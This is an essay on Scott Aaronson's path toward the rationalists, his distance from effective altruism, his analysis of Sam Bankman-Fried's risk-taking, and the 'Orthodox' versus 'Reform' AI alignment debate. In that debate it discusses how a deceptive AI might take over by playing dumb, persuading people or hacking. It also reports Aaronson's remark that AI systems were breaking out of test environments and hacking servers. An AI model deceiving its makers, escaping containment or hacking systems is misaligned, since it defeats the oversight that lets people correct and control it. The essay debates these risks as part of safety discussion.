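# Scott Aaronson, Effective Altruism and the Rationalists on AI Risk

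## How Aaronson went from outside critic to self-described rationalist

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently, and has written a blog called Shtetl-Optimized for about twenty years. Much of the blog is about his own field, but it also records his long argument with the rationalist community. He came to know the community in the mid-2000s and criticised it for years. In 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in June 2025 he declared himself a rationalist.

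The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Its members care about reasoning well and about the danger of advanced AI. Kleske's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026) traces the movement to internet forums of the early 2000s, where amateur programmers and philosophers set out to overcome the cognitive biases that psychologists had documented. Their main tool was Bayesian reasoning, holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the political newsletter Slow Boring, publishes predictions with probabilities attached and later checks how wrong he was. He credits the rationalists with the idea and says the practice requires some willingness to be impolite.

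Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the best-known rationalist blogger, described effective altruists more simply in Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* as people who try to pick good charities. Effective altruists and rationalists both support work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. Many rationalists consider alignment the central problem, while effective altruists weigh it against causes such as global poverty and animal welfare when deciding what to fund.

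People and money move between effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, distributed $875,150 in the grant round covered by its *April 2019* report. It gave $150,000 of this to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, and $50,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its managers also recommended $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad winners copies of Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, but the Centre for Effective Altruism did not approve that grant.

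Whether Aaronson was a rationalist before 2025 depends on what counts as belonging to the community. He began sharing rationalists' beliefs, using their methods, spending time with them and calling himself one at quite different times.

Aaronson had known Robin Hanson, the economist behind Overcoming Bias, since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006. He recorded a video conversation with Yudkowsky about quantum mechanics and the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world. He apologised in the accompanying post, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in case the two had agreed too much.

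He was also comfortable with the rationalists' methods. In Rationally Speaking's *Scott Aaronson on "The theorem that proves rationalists can't disagree"*, a podcast episode from his years at MIT, he discussed a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that rationalists often cite. Suppose two people start from the same prior probabilities and update them as perfect Bayesians. Aumann proved that if each knows the other's current estimate of some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. The conversation also covered how to reconcile the theorem with the fact that real people disagree all the time, and why anyone should favour a belief merely because it is their own.

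Aaronson was hesitant to adopt the rationalists' beliefs about AI. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he allowed that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but he thought this less likely than his fellow nerds supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease and climate change. Hanson quoted the post at length in *Aaronson on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias, so the two bloggers were already discussing the subject in 2008, with Aaronson on the sceptical side.

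### The 2019 review

In October 2019, Aaronson's *Book Review* discussed *The AI Does Not Hate You*, British journalist Tom Chivers's account of the rationalists. Aaronson praised Chivers for being nearly the only outsider to ask whether the rationalists' ideas were true rather than whether they were offensive. Chivers had written that it was fair to call Aaronson a member of the community, but Aaronson replied that he had never considered himself one. He had regarded the fear of runaway AI as a distraction from climate change, and the community's more cult-like features had repelled him. He had even toyed with renaming his blog "More Wrong".

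He had nevertheless drawn much closer in recent years, and he gave four reasons. He had learned who his friends were during a public dispute over a comment he posted on his blog in 2014. Progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, had persuaded him that human-level AI within his lifetime was a real possibility. He could answer people who called the rationalists a cult by pointing to Alexander's writing, which was full of doubts and second thoughts. Finally, researchers on AI risk had begun to publish papers that interested him, at about the time his former student Paul Christiano left quantum computing for the field. A reader pointed out that MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private, and Aaronson reworded the passage to refer to AI-risk research in general.

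Another reader, Matthew Green, raised a more serious objection. Two of Aaronson's reasons, the dispute and the blogging, were social. Aaronson had also written that he still did not know whether the danger of AI was worth worrying about in his lifetime or even over 500 years. Green thought this was a good enough basis for joining a club but a poor one for joining an intellectual movement.

If anything, Green was generous. Alexander conceded in Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* that he was not enough of a mathematician to say much about the technical work on AI, so the quality of his essays is no evidence about the risk. Interesting papers are evidence that a theorist could find something to do in the field, not that the danger is real. Only the progress in deep learning bears on how likely the danger is, and it had moved Aaronson from disbelief to uncertainty.

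Aaronson answered that the community has no creed or membership, and that people come and go depending on whether the talk interests them. He had been to some LessWrong meetups in Austin and could not remember AI risk ever being the topic. He agreed with Green that the seriousness of the risk and the appeal of the community were separate questions, and said he had tried to keep them apart. When someone else asked who the rationalists were, he named readers of Alexander's blog, people who live or spend time in rationalist group houses, people who attend the meetups, and people mocked on the online forum SneerClub. None of these criteria is a belief, and Aaronson already met most of them.

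This is a reasonable answer about his own conduct. It is less helpful to anyone who took his growing friendliness toward the rationalists as a sign that they were right, and one admiring reader in the same thread spoke of "validation". In 2019 that friendliness had much more to do with the rationalists' company than with AI.

### The 2025 announcement

By June 2025 Aaronson was ready to call himself a rationalist. He had just attended LessOnline, a conference of rationalist bloggers at Lighthaven, the community's campus in Berkeley, California. When he asked Alexander whether there was an initiation ritual, Alexander replied that Aaronson had gone through it two decades earlier without noticing. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, Aaronson explained that he had held back for so long because of the community's preoccupation with AI, its way of life, its resemblance to a cult, and his fear of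 ridicule.

Aaronson dropped his objection about AI because of the evidence. Fifteen years earlier, he had shared the rationalists' outlook and most of their positions, but could not see why they worried about this one science-fiction scenario above all others. By 2025 he thought their biggest mistake had been expecting the revolution too late and assuming it would need many new ideas, when it had mostly needed more computing power and training data. The essayist Freddie deBoer objected in the comments that no empirical evidence supported "AI maximalism". Aaronson replied by asking what would change the mind of someone whom the previous ten years had not persuaded. Later events have supported his view. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), he noted that AI systems were now breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers, which people had once mocked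 the rationalists for predicting. A month later he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of the age.

Aaronson's objection to the rationalists' way of life mostly faded with time. He had pictured people in their twenties who lived in group houses and worked for organisations they had invented, while he was a married professor with two children. Many rationalists had since married and had children too, and he spent part of the conference in a session on parenting. One commenter doubted that the picture had ever been accurate, since many rationalists live far from California and know the community only online.

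### The charge that the rationalists are a cult

Aaronson had himself taken seriously the charge that the rationalists were a cult. Yudkowsky writes in parables and teaches that the fate of life on earth rests with the few who understand the stakes, and Aaronson acknowledged that groups that talk like this have a bad record. But at Lighthaven he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else, and he found that younger writers had taken over much of Yudkowsky's role. He thought that if the rationalists were a cult, so were the Bloomsbury Group and the early Royal Society. The computer scientist William Gasarch argued in the comments that LessWrong is not a cult because it welcomes dissent, which cults forbid.

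The test is sound, within limits. Aaronson himself passed it within hours of declaring himself a rationalist, when he started a heated argument with several of the others. But judging the rationalists at a conference favours them. A commenter called teradimich wrote that Aaronson was meeting only the most sociable and successful rationalists, and that life had become worse for many others, including the commenter, after they discovered Yudkowsky's ideas.

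Recent critics also object to more than the suppression of disagreement. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the community of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and considers this history relevant now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI. Kleske writes about violence and institutional failure in the movement, and the primer traces the intellectual origins of the leading AI companies to it. A community can tolerate open disagreement and still fail to protect its members or hold more influence than outsiders can check, and a few good days at Lighthaven are not enough to show whether this one does.

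In September 2026, Aaronson gave a different answer to people who think that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, the rationalists like a cult, and Yudkowsky like a messianic prophet. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) replied "yes, yes, and yes", but argued that the resemblance no longer mattered because believing in transformative AI now required only reading the front page. This is a good answer to people who reject the forecast because of who makes it, but it doesn't address the complaints about how the community treats people.

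### Ridicule and the New York Times

Aaronson wrote that the deepest reason for his delay was fear of being sneered at. For years he had looked for an explanation of the community reasonable enough to stop the mockery. He gave up the search and decided not to care, a change he credited to psychological struggle and a more secure place in the world rather than to any new fact about the rationalists.

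Aaronson's example of the old fear was a dispute over Alexander. In June 2020 Alexander took his blog offline because Cade Metz, who was writing an article for the New York Times, planned to print his full name. Five years later, Aaronson recalled feeling certain that the whole community might be about to implode. When the article came out in February 2021, he titled his response *A grand anticlimax*. He complained that Metz had left out much of what the two of them had discussed, including that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Donald Trump, and he objected to the description of rationalist thinking as "cold". The threat had shrunk within eight months, but Aaronson waited another four years to call himself a rationalist. A general fear of disapproval seems to explain the delay better than the dispute with the Times does.

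Aaronson's announcement drew the expected ridicule. Users of one forum discussed it under the heading *yes scott we know you are*. They already considered him a rationalist, as Chivers and Alexander had for years.

### What changed in his beliefs

At LessOnline, Aaronson chose to argue about the subject on which he thought he differed most from other rationalists. He has argued since 2013 that a living brain, unlike a computer program, perhaps cannot be copied, paused and rewound. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Tiny quantum details left over from the beginning of the universe might grow, through chaotic processes in the brain, until they affect what a person does. If so, no one could copy that person exactly or predict them fully, because the necessary measurements would disturb or destroy the quantum state. Aaronson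 offers this only as a possible clue to free will and consciousness. Most rationalists expect that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be a mind like any other.

Aaronson's *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026) describes consciousness as still extremely mysterious, even though AI systems now converse well. That uncertainty hardly affects his view of the danger from AI. In the comments on his 2019 review, he pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 regardless of whether it really wanted to.

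Aaronson also remarked in the 2025 post that all his beliefs were the same as before. The examples he gave (computer scientist, Democratic voter, liberal Zionist, Jew) are mostly loyalties that nobody expected him to drop. His remark is believable for the week in which he took the name, but not for a longer period. In October 2019 he did not think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, was only 10 or 20 years away. He agreed with a commenter that no AI would pass the Turing test in 2029, even a version that required only fooling a competent judge in a text conversation. Less than six years later he was faulting the rationalists for having expected the AI revolution too late. His views on minds and politics stayed roughly the same, but he came to expect AI to transform the world much sooner, and he had withdrawn his first objection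 to the rationalists for that reason.

### A looser tie to effective altruism

Aaronson has not similarly declared himself an effective altruist, although he has spent time among effective altruists and once spoke at a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers that they and the rationalists run at Oxford. The way he gave away money shows some of his distance from effective altruism.

In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, posted on 20 January 2022, Aaronson (2022) invited charities to apply for a share of $200,000. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects. Tallinn let Aaronson choose the recipients freely, though ideally the grants would have some bearing on the survival and flourishing of civilisation. Applicants only had to send an email or leave a blog comment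 with a link and a paragraph. About 20 proposals arrived, in diverse fields. Aaronson reported in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that he had divided the whole sum among organisations that offer extra mathematics and science teaching.

Alexander used the case in his February 2022 essay on microgrants, where he asked why anyone should run a small grants programme when large foundations already employ experts. He suggested two possible reasons for Aaronson to do so. Aaronson's values might differ from those of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to EA, which had given $786,830 to crustacean welfare. He might think science education more important than the big funders do, or care more about the deep understanding of nature and less about the balance of pleasure and suffering. Or he might know the field better, since he had been a student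 and a teacher at one of the groups he chose, and readers of his blog could advise him on others.

Both suggestions are Alexander's guesses, and they are compatible. If expertise alone explained Aaronson's choice, it would be quite orthodox EA, since the movement advises people to work where they have an advantage. The difference in values would set him further apart from the movement. The previous year, the EA fund that had supported MIRI applied to Tallinn's fund for up to $1.5 million, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report. Aaronson thus funded mathematics teaching for children with money from a source that EA organisations also hoped to draw on.

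Aaronson opened a second round, for $250,000, in September 2022. It is weaker evidence of his priorities, because the donor had specified advanced science and mathematics education before asking his advice. In *WINNERS of the Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, he later identified the donor as the Packard Foundation, a charity outside the EA movement. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of one of EA's largest donors.

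## What Aaronson concluded from the FTX collapse

The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT physics graduate who ran FTX from the Bahamas and had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. Beck (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, recounts FTX's collapse. In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet revealed how closely FTX's finances were tied to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda. Within about three days his estimated net worth fell from $15 billion to below zero.

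A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts, including wire fraud against FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders (AllSides, *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence*, 2024). The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). An appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026) and took his case to the Supreme Court in September (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026).

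The collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, which had used Bankman-Fried's money to support AI safety and other EA causes. According to Beck, the fund granted $160 million in 2022, including $33 million to groups connected with William MacAskill, the philosopher who led the EA movement and helped run the fund. Aaronson was then five months into his year at OpenAI and had thought of entering his ideas about AI safety in the fund's essay contest. He presented them to UT Austin's Effective Altruism club instead. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* opens by calling the collapse a calamity for a community that had counted on this money. Aaronson said he felt terrible about "all the projects left in the lurch" and about FTX's customers, and that a tiny silver lining was that the audience would now get his thoughts for free.

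### The argument about blame

Aaronson taught at MIT while Bankman-Fried was a student there, but the two never met. They were both nerdy children from middle-class Jewish families, went to the same summer mathematics camp, and knew many of the same people. Aaronson expected critics to treat the scandal as proof that nobody should trust science-minded idealists who want to save the world, including him.

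Aaronson responded within days of the collapse, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*. He argued that people are answerable for what they did, not for what someone like them might have done. He had personal reasons for holding this principle. Since the dispute over his 2014 blog comment, he wrote, thousands of people on social media had said that he seemed like the sort of man who could have harassed women, while accepting that he had not. He rejected that standard for himself and so would not apply it to anyone else. If Bankman-Fried had gambled away his customers' deposits and lied about it, Aaronson condemned him utterly, but he refused to condemn an imaginary Bankman-Fried who had done neither.

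The argument also depends on the imaginary Bankman-Fried being admirable. Aaronson thought an investor who made billions and gave nearly all of it to effective charities would be well ahead of most people morally. As a teenager, he had thought of taking a highly paid job in order to donate most of the income, before the idea was called "earning to give". He decided against it partly because he lacked the brazenness that business requires and partly, he admitted, because he was selfish and preferred quantum computing and family life.

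Bankman-Fried took customers' deposits and lied about it, which is plainly wrong. Aaronson thought that critics who condemned him simply for being a cryptocurrency billionaire who talked about EA were sparing him blame for the terrible thing he had done.

Aaronson illustrated this by imagining that Apollo 11 had nearly succeeded but exploded in lunar orbit, killing all three astronauts, because of a tiny crack in an oxygen tank. In his scenario, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had secretly used a cheaper material to hide a budget overrun. People could learn a lot from such a disaster about oxygen tanks, inspections, von Braun and NASA's safety culture. But they would be wrong to conclude that sending people to the moon was doomed from the start, or that the engineers' expertise was worthless.

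The comparison holds only if the fraud, like the crack, was a fault in an otherwise sound project. Several commenters on Aaronson's post thought the project was unsound even before customers' deposits were misused. One of them, KFS, argued that ordinary financial markets do outsiders some good by putting a price on real risks, whereas people who make money in cryptocurrency mostly take it from other traders. Aaronson conceded that there was a substantial case for calling cryptocurrency a Ponzi scheme, but he found it hard to see a moral difference between trading it and trading options or bonds. That answer was inadequate, because his defence of earning to give assumes that the earning does little harm, and the commenters were disputing that assumption.

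### Why Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk mattered

Aaronson also had a theory that Bankman-Fried was led astray by how he valued money. Bankman-Fried openly favoured linear valuation, in which every extra dollar counts as much as the last. Aaronson imagined Bankman-Fried coming to him for advice at MIT in 2013, and decided he would have urged him to adopt a concave utility, in which each extra dollar counts for less, so that a sure sum can be better than a gamble with a higher average payoff.

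Aaronson's example was a choice between a sure $1 billion and a 50% chance of $15 billion. The gamble is worth $7.5 billion on average, so someone who values money linearly takes it. Aaronson first suggested a concave valuation, the logarithmic one, which treats every doubling of wealth as equally good. Because the odds are even and winning pays 15 times the sure sum, the gamble is then worth taking only if losing leaves more than a fifteenth of that sum, or about $67 million. In Aaronson's version, losing leaves the gambler, his customers, his employees and the whole EA movement with less than nothing, and nobody who values money logarithmically would accept even a small chance of that.

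The difference grows when the bets are repeated. Suppose a gambler can keep making an even-money bet that wins 51% of the time. Staking everything each time raises the gambler's average wealth by 2% a round, or about 22% over ten rounds. But anyone who loses once is left with nothing, and only about one gambler in 840 wins all ten rounds. The average rises only because that rare winner ends up with 1,024 times the original stake.

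The Kelly criterion sets the size of each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that means staking 2% of current wealth, the difference between the chances of winning and losing. A typical fortune takes about 3,500 rounds to double, but no run of losses can wipe the gambler out. Even a gambler with no taste for caution has a reason to bet this way because, as Duyal Yolcu pointed out in the comments, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to finish ahead of someone who bets differently over a long enough series of bets.

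Bankman-Fried seems to have applied his view to far more than money. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, Aaronson wrote that in Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite*, Bankman-Fried repeatedly considers flipping a coin that would triple the earth if it landed heads and destroy it if tails, and always chooses to flip. The average outcome of one flip is one and a half earths, but after ten flips the chance that any earth remains is 1 in 1,024.

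### What the point about risk leaves out

A concave utility function makes a person more cautious about theft but does not rule it out. Suppose a man with $1 billion values money logarithmically and can steal another billion. If getting caught would leave him with $67 million, stealing still has the higher expected utility as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 20%.

Readers accused Aaronson of treating a moral failure as a technical one. He replied in the comments on his post that the choice between linear and concave valuation was as deep a question about human values as any, expressed in terms a technical person would understand. He agreed that stealing is wrong even if the thief sincerely plans to invest the money and repay the victims double. He added that anyone who says Bankman-Fried had no right to impose his appetite for risk on his customers has moved from utilitarianism,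 which judges actions by their consequences, to deontology, which holds that some duties apply regardless of the consequences.

In the post, Aaronson suspected that deontology would be "a lost cause with this particular undergrad". His point about risk is good advice for a committed utilitarian who would not listen to anything else. It is less convincing as an account of what was wrong with the fraud, which, on the appeals court's view, did not depend on whether any bet won or lost. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported the court's holding that Bankman-Fried defrauded his customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it.

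Linear valuation is also more reasonable for a donor than Aaronson allowed. A person's tenth million dollars usually buys less happiness than the first, but a charity fighting a widespread disease may use its tenth million almost as well as its first. A commenter called dankane gave the example of a charitable lottery. A hundred people each put in $1,000 they planned to donate, and a randomly chosen winner researches where to give the $100,000. Each donor controls the same amount on average, and the money goes to a better-researched cause. Yet donors who valued their giving logarithmically would refuse to take part. Aaronson replied that the lottery's downside was trivial. Dankane took this as support for his view that Bankman-Fried's mistake was to ignore the damage to other people and to EA's reputation.

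Dankane then imagined someone offering to give $1 billion to Bankman-Fried's chosen charity immediately, in return for whatever profits he eventually made. Bankman-Fried would still make the same bets with other people's money, but the charity would no longer bear any risk. His conduct would be just as wrong, so his attitude to risky donations cannot fully explain why it was wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reached a conclusion close to Aaronson's for a different reason. She argued that research on existential risk from AI was short of talented people, not money. Extra billions would therefore have done it relatively little good, while a scandal could drive away the people it needed. Valuing each extra dollar almost as much as the last makes most sense for a donor whose gifts are small compared with the cause. Bankman-Fried's fortune was huge compared with the field of AI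 safety, so even by his own reasoning he had good reason to be cautious.

### Was Bankman-Fried sincere?

Some readers thought Aaronson was naive to discuss Bankman-Fried's philosophy at all. A commenter called MK was 95% convinced that FTX was a plain scam and that EA was a front to make Bankman-Fried look admirable.

Aaronson gave several reasons to think otherwise. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance because MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give, and he had been donating since his first job, at the trading firm Jane Street. People from the EA movement had founded and run Alameda. He worked constantly, showed little interest in luxury and talked freely to journalists, which would be odd for a conscious fraudster. Above all, a man who only wanted to be rich could have held on to FTX for years without taking more big risks. Bankman-Fried kept risking everything, and to Aaronson this made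 sense only if Bankman-Fried was irrational or really was trying to maximise expected money, as he said he was.

The evidence about Bankman-Fried's way of life is weak. Commenters pointed to a $40 million penthouse. Aaronson answered that about ten people shared it and that Bankman-Fried preferred a beanbag chair at the office. But a former trader posting as Tu, who had friends in common with Bankman-Fried, said Bankman-Fried usually slept in the penthouse. The argument from risk is better, although it does not rule out ambition. MK suggested that Bankman-Fried wanted to join the likes of Elon Musk, and that $10 billion in doubtful assets was not enough for that.

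Bankman-Fried's later conduct has made his beliefs harder to judge. In 2022 Aaronson cited Bankman-Fried's large donations to Joe Biden's campaign as evidence that he gave real money to causes he believed in. But in January 2026, Beck reports, Bankman-Fried posted a thread entitled "Why I became a Republican in 2022", and he was soon lobbying Donald Trump for a pardon. A prisoner seeking a pardon has reason to rewrite his past, so the thread is weak evidence of what he believed before the collapse, though it does show how readily he will change his professed beliefs when he needs something.

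### How much of the blame belongs to EA

Showing that Bankman-Fried was sincere does not necessarily help EA. The law professor Michael Dorf also considered him a genuine effective altruist, and blamed the fraud on that. Dorf argued in Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* that EA is rooted in a form of utilitarianism in which the ends justify the means. In his view, the lying and stealing were part of the plan, and "the only bug was getting caught". Dorf still saw much to be said for trying to do the most good with each charitable dollar, but he objected to earning to give as Bankman-Fried practised it.

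When a commenter suggested that Bankman-Fried had betrayed his beliefs out of greed, Aaronson replied that religious people had done most of their worst deeds by following their beliefs. He accepted that the case showed the dangers of a severe utilitarianism with linear valuation and almost no fixed duties, which might be too risky for fallible people even if it worked in theory. He said he had never held that view, and he favoured a moderate version that gives likely consequences much more weight than most people do.

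Dorf and Aaronson disagree mainly about whether earning to give can be separated from the reasoning that excused the theft. Aaronson's moderate version avoids that reasoning, but only because it keeps some duties that a good cause does not override. Those duties would have forbidden taking FTX customers' money, whether Bankman-Fried valued money linearly or logarithmically.

The journalist David Morris goes further than Dorf in *Stealing the Future* (2025), where he treats EA as the main cause of the fraud. Beck, reviewing the book, was not persuaded that EA was the dominant influence and thought a gambler's personality might have mattered at least as much. He compared Bankman-Fried with Elizabeth Holmes, who committed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos without being an effective altruist. In a comment on Aaronson's post, David Karger told a similar story, in which an idealist has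 early success, is corrupted by it and starts to cut corners. He added that linear valuation had justified many of the actions that made Bankman-Fried rich, so it was no surprise that Bankman-Fried defended it. Aaronson agreed with Karger's story and said he had thought it too obvious to spell out. But if Karger is right, the philosophy was partly an excuse, and a better theory of risk might only have led Bankman-Fried to look for another excuse.

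### How Aaronson revised his view

On 16 November 2022, Aaronson updated his post after the journalist Kelsey Piper published an interview in which Bankman-Fried was surprisingly cynical. He stood by his main points about risk and blame, but thought he understood Bankman-Fried's psychology much less well than he had supposed. He also regretted leaving out the drug use, the impulsiveness and the apparent lying.

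Aaronson was also willing to learn from Tu, who agreed that Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was close to the central issue, but said that FTX failed because Bankman-Fried was stealing billions of dollars and did not respect the truth. On 15 December Aaronson added that a post by Sarah Constantin, a former guest blogger on his site, was the one he should have written. He later described it as carefully explaining how Bankman-Fried had misunderstood the Kelly criterion, and how many of Bankman-Fried's later errors followed from that. Preferring Constantin's post was therefore consistent with Aaronson's own theory about risk.

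After the verdict in November 2023, Aaronson defended the theory again and went further. He argued that with only "minor" changes, Bankman-Fried could still have been running a multibillion-dollar business honestly and giving the profits to pandemic prevention and AI risk. FTX had earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year in fees, and the bankruptcy team had recovered more than 90% of the missing customer funds, so better accounting might have prevented the collapse. Aaronson also argued that Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism was real. Adam Yedidia, a former student of Aaronson's who later testified against Bankman-Fried, had persuaded him to become a vegan.

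The fees are the best evidence that an honest FTX was possible, but Sebastian Zimmer, who knew people involved with the company, challenged that evidence in the comments. He wrote that customers came to FTX because Alameda was always ready to trade with them at a loss. Without that help, FTX might have been honest but much smaller. Aaronson granted that this would undermine his argument if true, but he doubted that the small investors drawn by Super Bowl advertisements cared about Alameda.

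The recovered money is weaker evidence. Better accounting might have let FTX pay the customers who wanted to withdraw, but Bankman-Fried would still have taken their deposits. The recovery was also partly luck. According to Beck, Bankman-Fried had put $500 million of stolen customer funds into the AI company Anthropic. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, notes that this investment helped substantially to repay customers. Aaronson had praised Lewis for telling the story without hindsight, but here he relied on how one of the bets had turned out.

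Aaronson also thought it plausible that a single conversation could have set Bankman-Fried on a safer path, just as conversations had made him an effective altruist and a vegan. But Tu had already pointed out that Jane Street trains its traders to size their bets, so Bankman-Fried had been taught about the Kelly criterion at work and had still rejected it.

### AI safety work and EA money

Aaronson was relieved that Bankman-Fried had never funded his own research, but he hoped that the worthy organisations that had depended on Bankman-Fried would find other donors. He told any rich readers that they had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to become the saviour of effective altruism. He did not conclude that Bankman-Fried's money had discredited the AI safety work it paid for, which fits his argument that a researcher who took a grant in good faith is not to blame for the donor's fraud.

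Aaronson was also reluctant to blame EA's leaders for trusting Bankman-Fried. When a commenter called util farmer said that the scandal reflected badly on the movement, Aaronson asked how EA organisations could have known what rival exchanges, which had a strong incentive to expose FTX, had apparently missed. He regarded the movement as one of the victims. Util farmer replied that EA should accept some discredit for a crooked donor, since it would have taken credit for a successful one.

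Aaronson's question is a fair defence against the charge that EA's leaders should have detected the fraud, but it does not explain why so much of the movement came to depend on one man. By Aaronson's account, effective altruists around the world had largely reoriented themselves around Bankman-Fried's pledge, and so staked their plans on a single cryptocurrency fortune. Aaronson's advice about risk also applies to the people who received the money, though he did not extend it to them. They could have seen the danger without suspecting a crime, because a crash in cryptocurrency prices could also have stopped the grants.

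## Where Aaronson agrees and disagrees with the rationalists about AI

In November 2022, Aaronson gave the Effective Altruism club a lecture, mostly about AI safety, in which he explained why he had kept his distance from the alignment movement since 2006. He asked the club to suppose that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people could no more stop it than chimpanzees can stop people. He could accept all of that and still ask, "What do you want me to do about it?"

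In Aaronson's experience, a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. Quantum computing researchers could prove theorems about large quantum computers before anyone had built one. AI alignment seemed to have neither experiments nor such a theory, so its researchers had no way to find out when they were wrong. He feared that people in such a field would end up working on whatever its leaders called important.

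Aaronson's objection applied EA's own test of tractability. He reminded the club that a problem has to be big, but extra work also has to make progress on it. He questioned the value of the work and left open how likely the disaster was, though in 2008 he had also doubted that it was likely. The test was hard for a young field to meet, since someone has to start working on a problem before there can be a theory of it.

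GPT-3, OpenAI's text model, and DALL-E, its image generator, convinced Aaronson that alignment had become tractable. He did not think that either could destroy the world or even intend to, and GPT-3 retained nothing from a conversation once it ended. But researchers could now release a system, watch what went wrong, try a safeguard and see whether it worked. Other scientists could recognise the result as progress.

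### Orthodox and Reform

That same month, in *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson named the two camps he saw in the field after branches of Judaism. He called Yudkowsky and MIRI "Orthodox" and counted himself in a looser "Reform" camp, which he thought included a large fraction of the AI safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between the camps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, answered all eight in the comments from the Orthodox side, calling four lopsided but basically right and the other four unfair.

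According to Aaronson, the Orthodox and Reform camps rank the dangers differently. The Orthodox think that a few elite engineers will save or doom humanity within a decade or two, and that climate change or a war over Taiwan matters only if it affects those engineers. They mostly fear an AI that deceives people while it pursues strange goals. Reform thinkers see AI as one of several connected dangers, and worry at least as much about bad people using it as a weapon, which they expect to threaten humanity sooner. Kokotajlo accepted this description but defended the Orthodox ranking. He guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI about a year before an AI could do it alone, and that there was around a 5% chance they would do so in that year. He put the risk from misaligned AI much higher.

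They also disagree about speed. Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox worry most about an AI that goes from seeming harmless to plotting against everyone within hours or days, and that they expect intelligence alone to overcome any physical obstacle. He worried more about a "slow-moving trainwreck" that informed people would see coming for decades but could not agree to prevent. He thought even a hostile AI would need a stable power supply, machines to act through and probably human allies. Kokotajlo called both descriptions of the Orthodox unfair. He replied that Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months, and that nobody denied that an AI needs electricity. For Kokotajlo, the question was how hard it would be for a very clever AI to get what it needed by playing dumb, persuading people or hacking.

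Neither picture has proved entirely right. No AI has taken over in an afternoon, but Aaronson's expectation of decades of warning now looks far too optimistic, since he wrote in September 2026 that the Singularity had already started. He also mentioned that he still unloaded his own dishwasher, which fits his doubts about how quickly intelligence turns into physical power. Those doubts have held up better than his timetable.

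Aaronson thought that studying existing AI systems was one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas were promising, and he wanted mainstream scientists to join the effort. He said that the Orthodox had little interest in these systems and rejected the norms of mainstream science as too slow. Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox would love mainstream scientists to get involved, but he doubted that they would act in time. He agreed that researchers get little feedback from reality about how to control a superhuman AI. He said this was one of the main reasons the Orthodox were pessimistic, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback.

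The lack of feedback had kept Aaronson out of the field, but it made Kokotajlo more afraid. Both reactions make sense, because a problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor choice of career, and if the problem is dangerous, the lack of progress makes it worse. Kokotajlo also asked how studying DALL-E's failures would show which methods could align an AI capable of deceiving its makers. Isaac Grosof, another commenter, gave the partial answer that if companies adopt safety techniques on today's systems, those techniques will be standard practice by the time dangerous systems arrive. That leaves Kokotajlo's question open, because the techniques help only if they still work on the dangerous systems.

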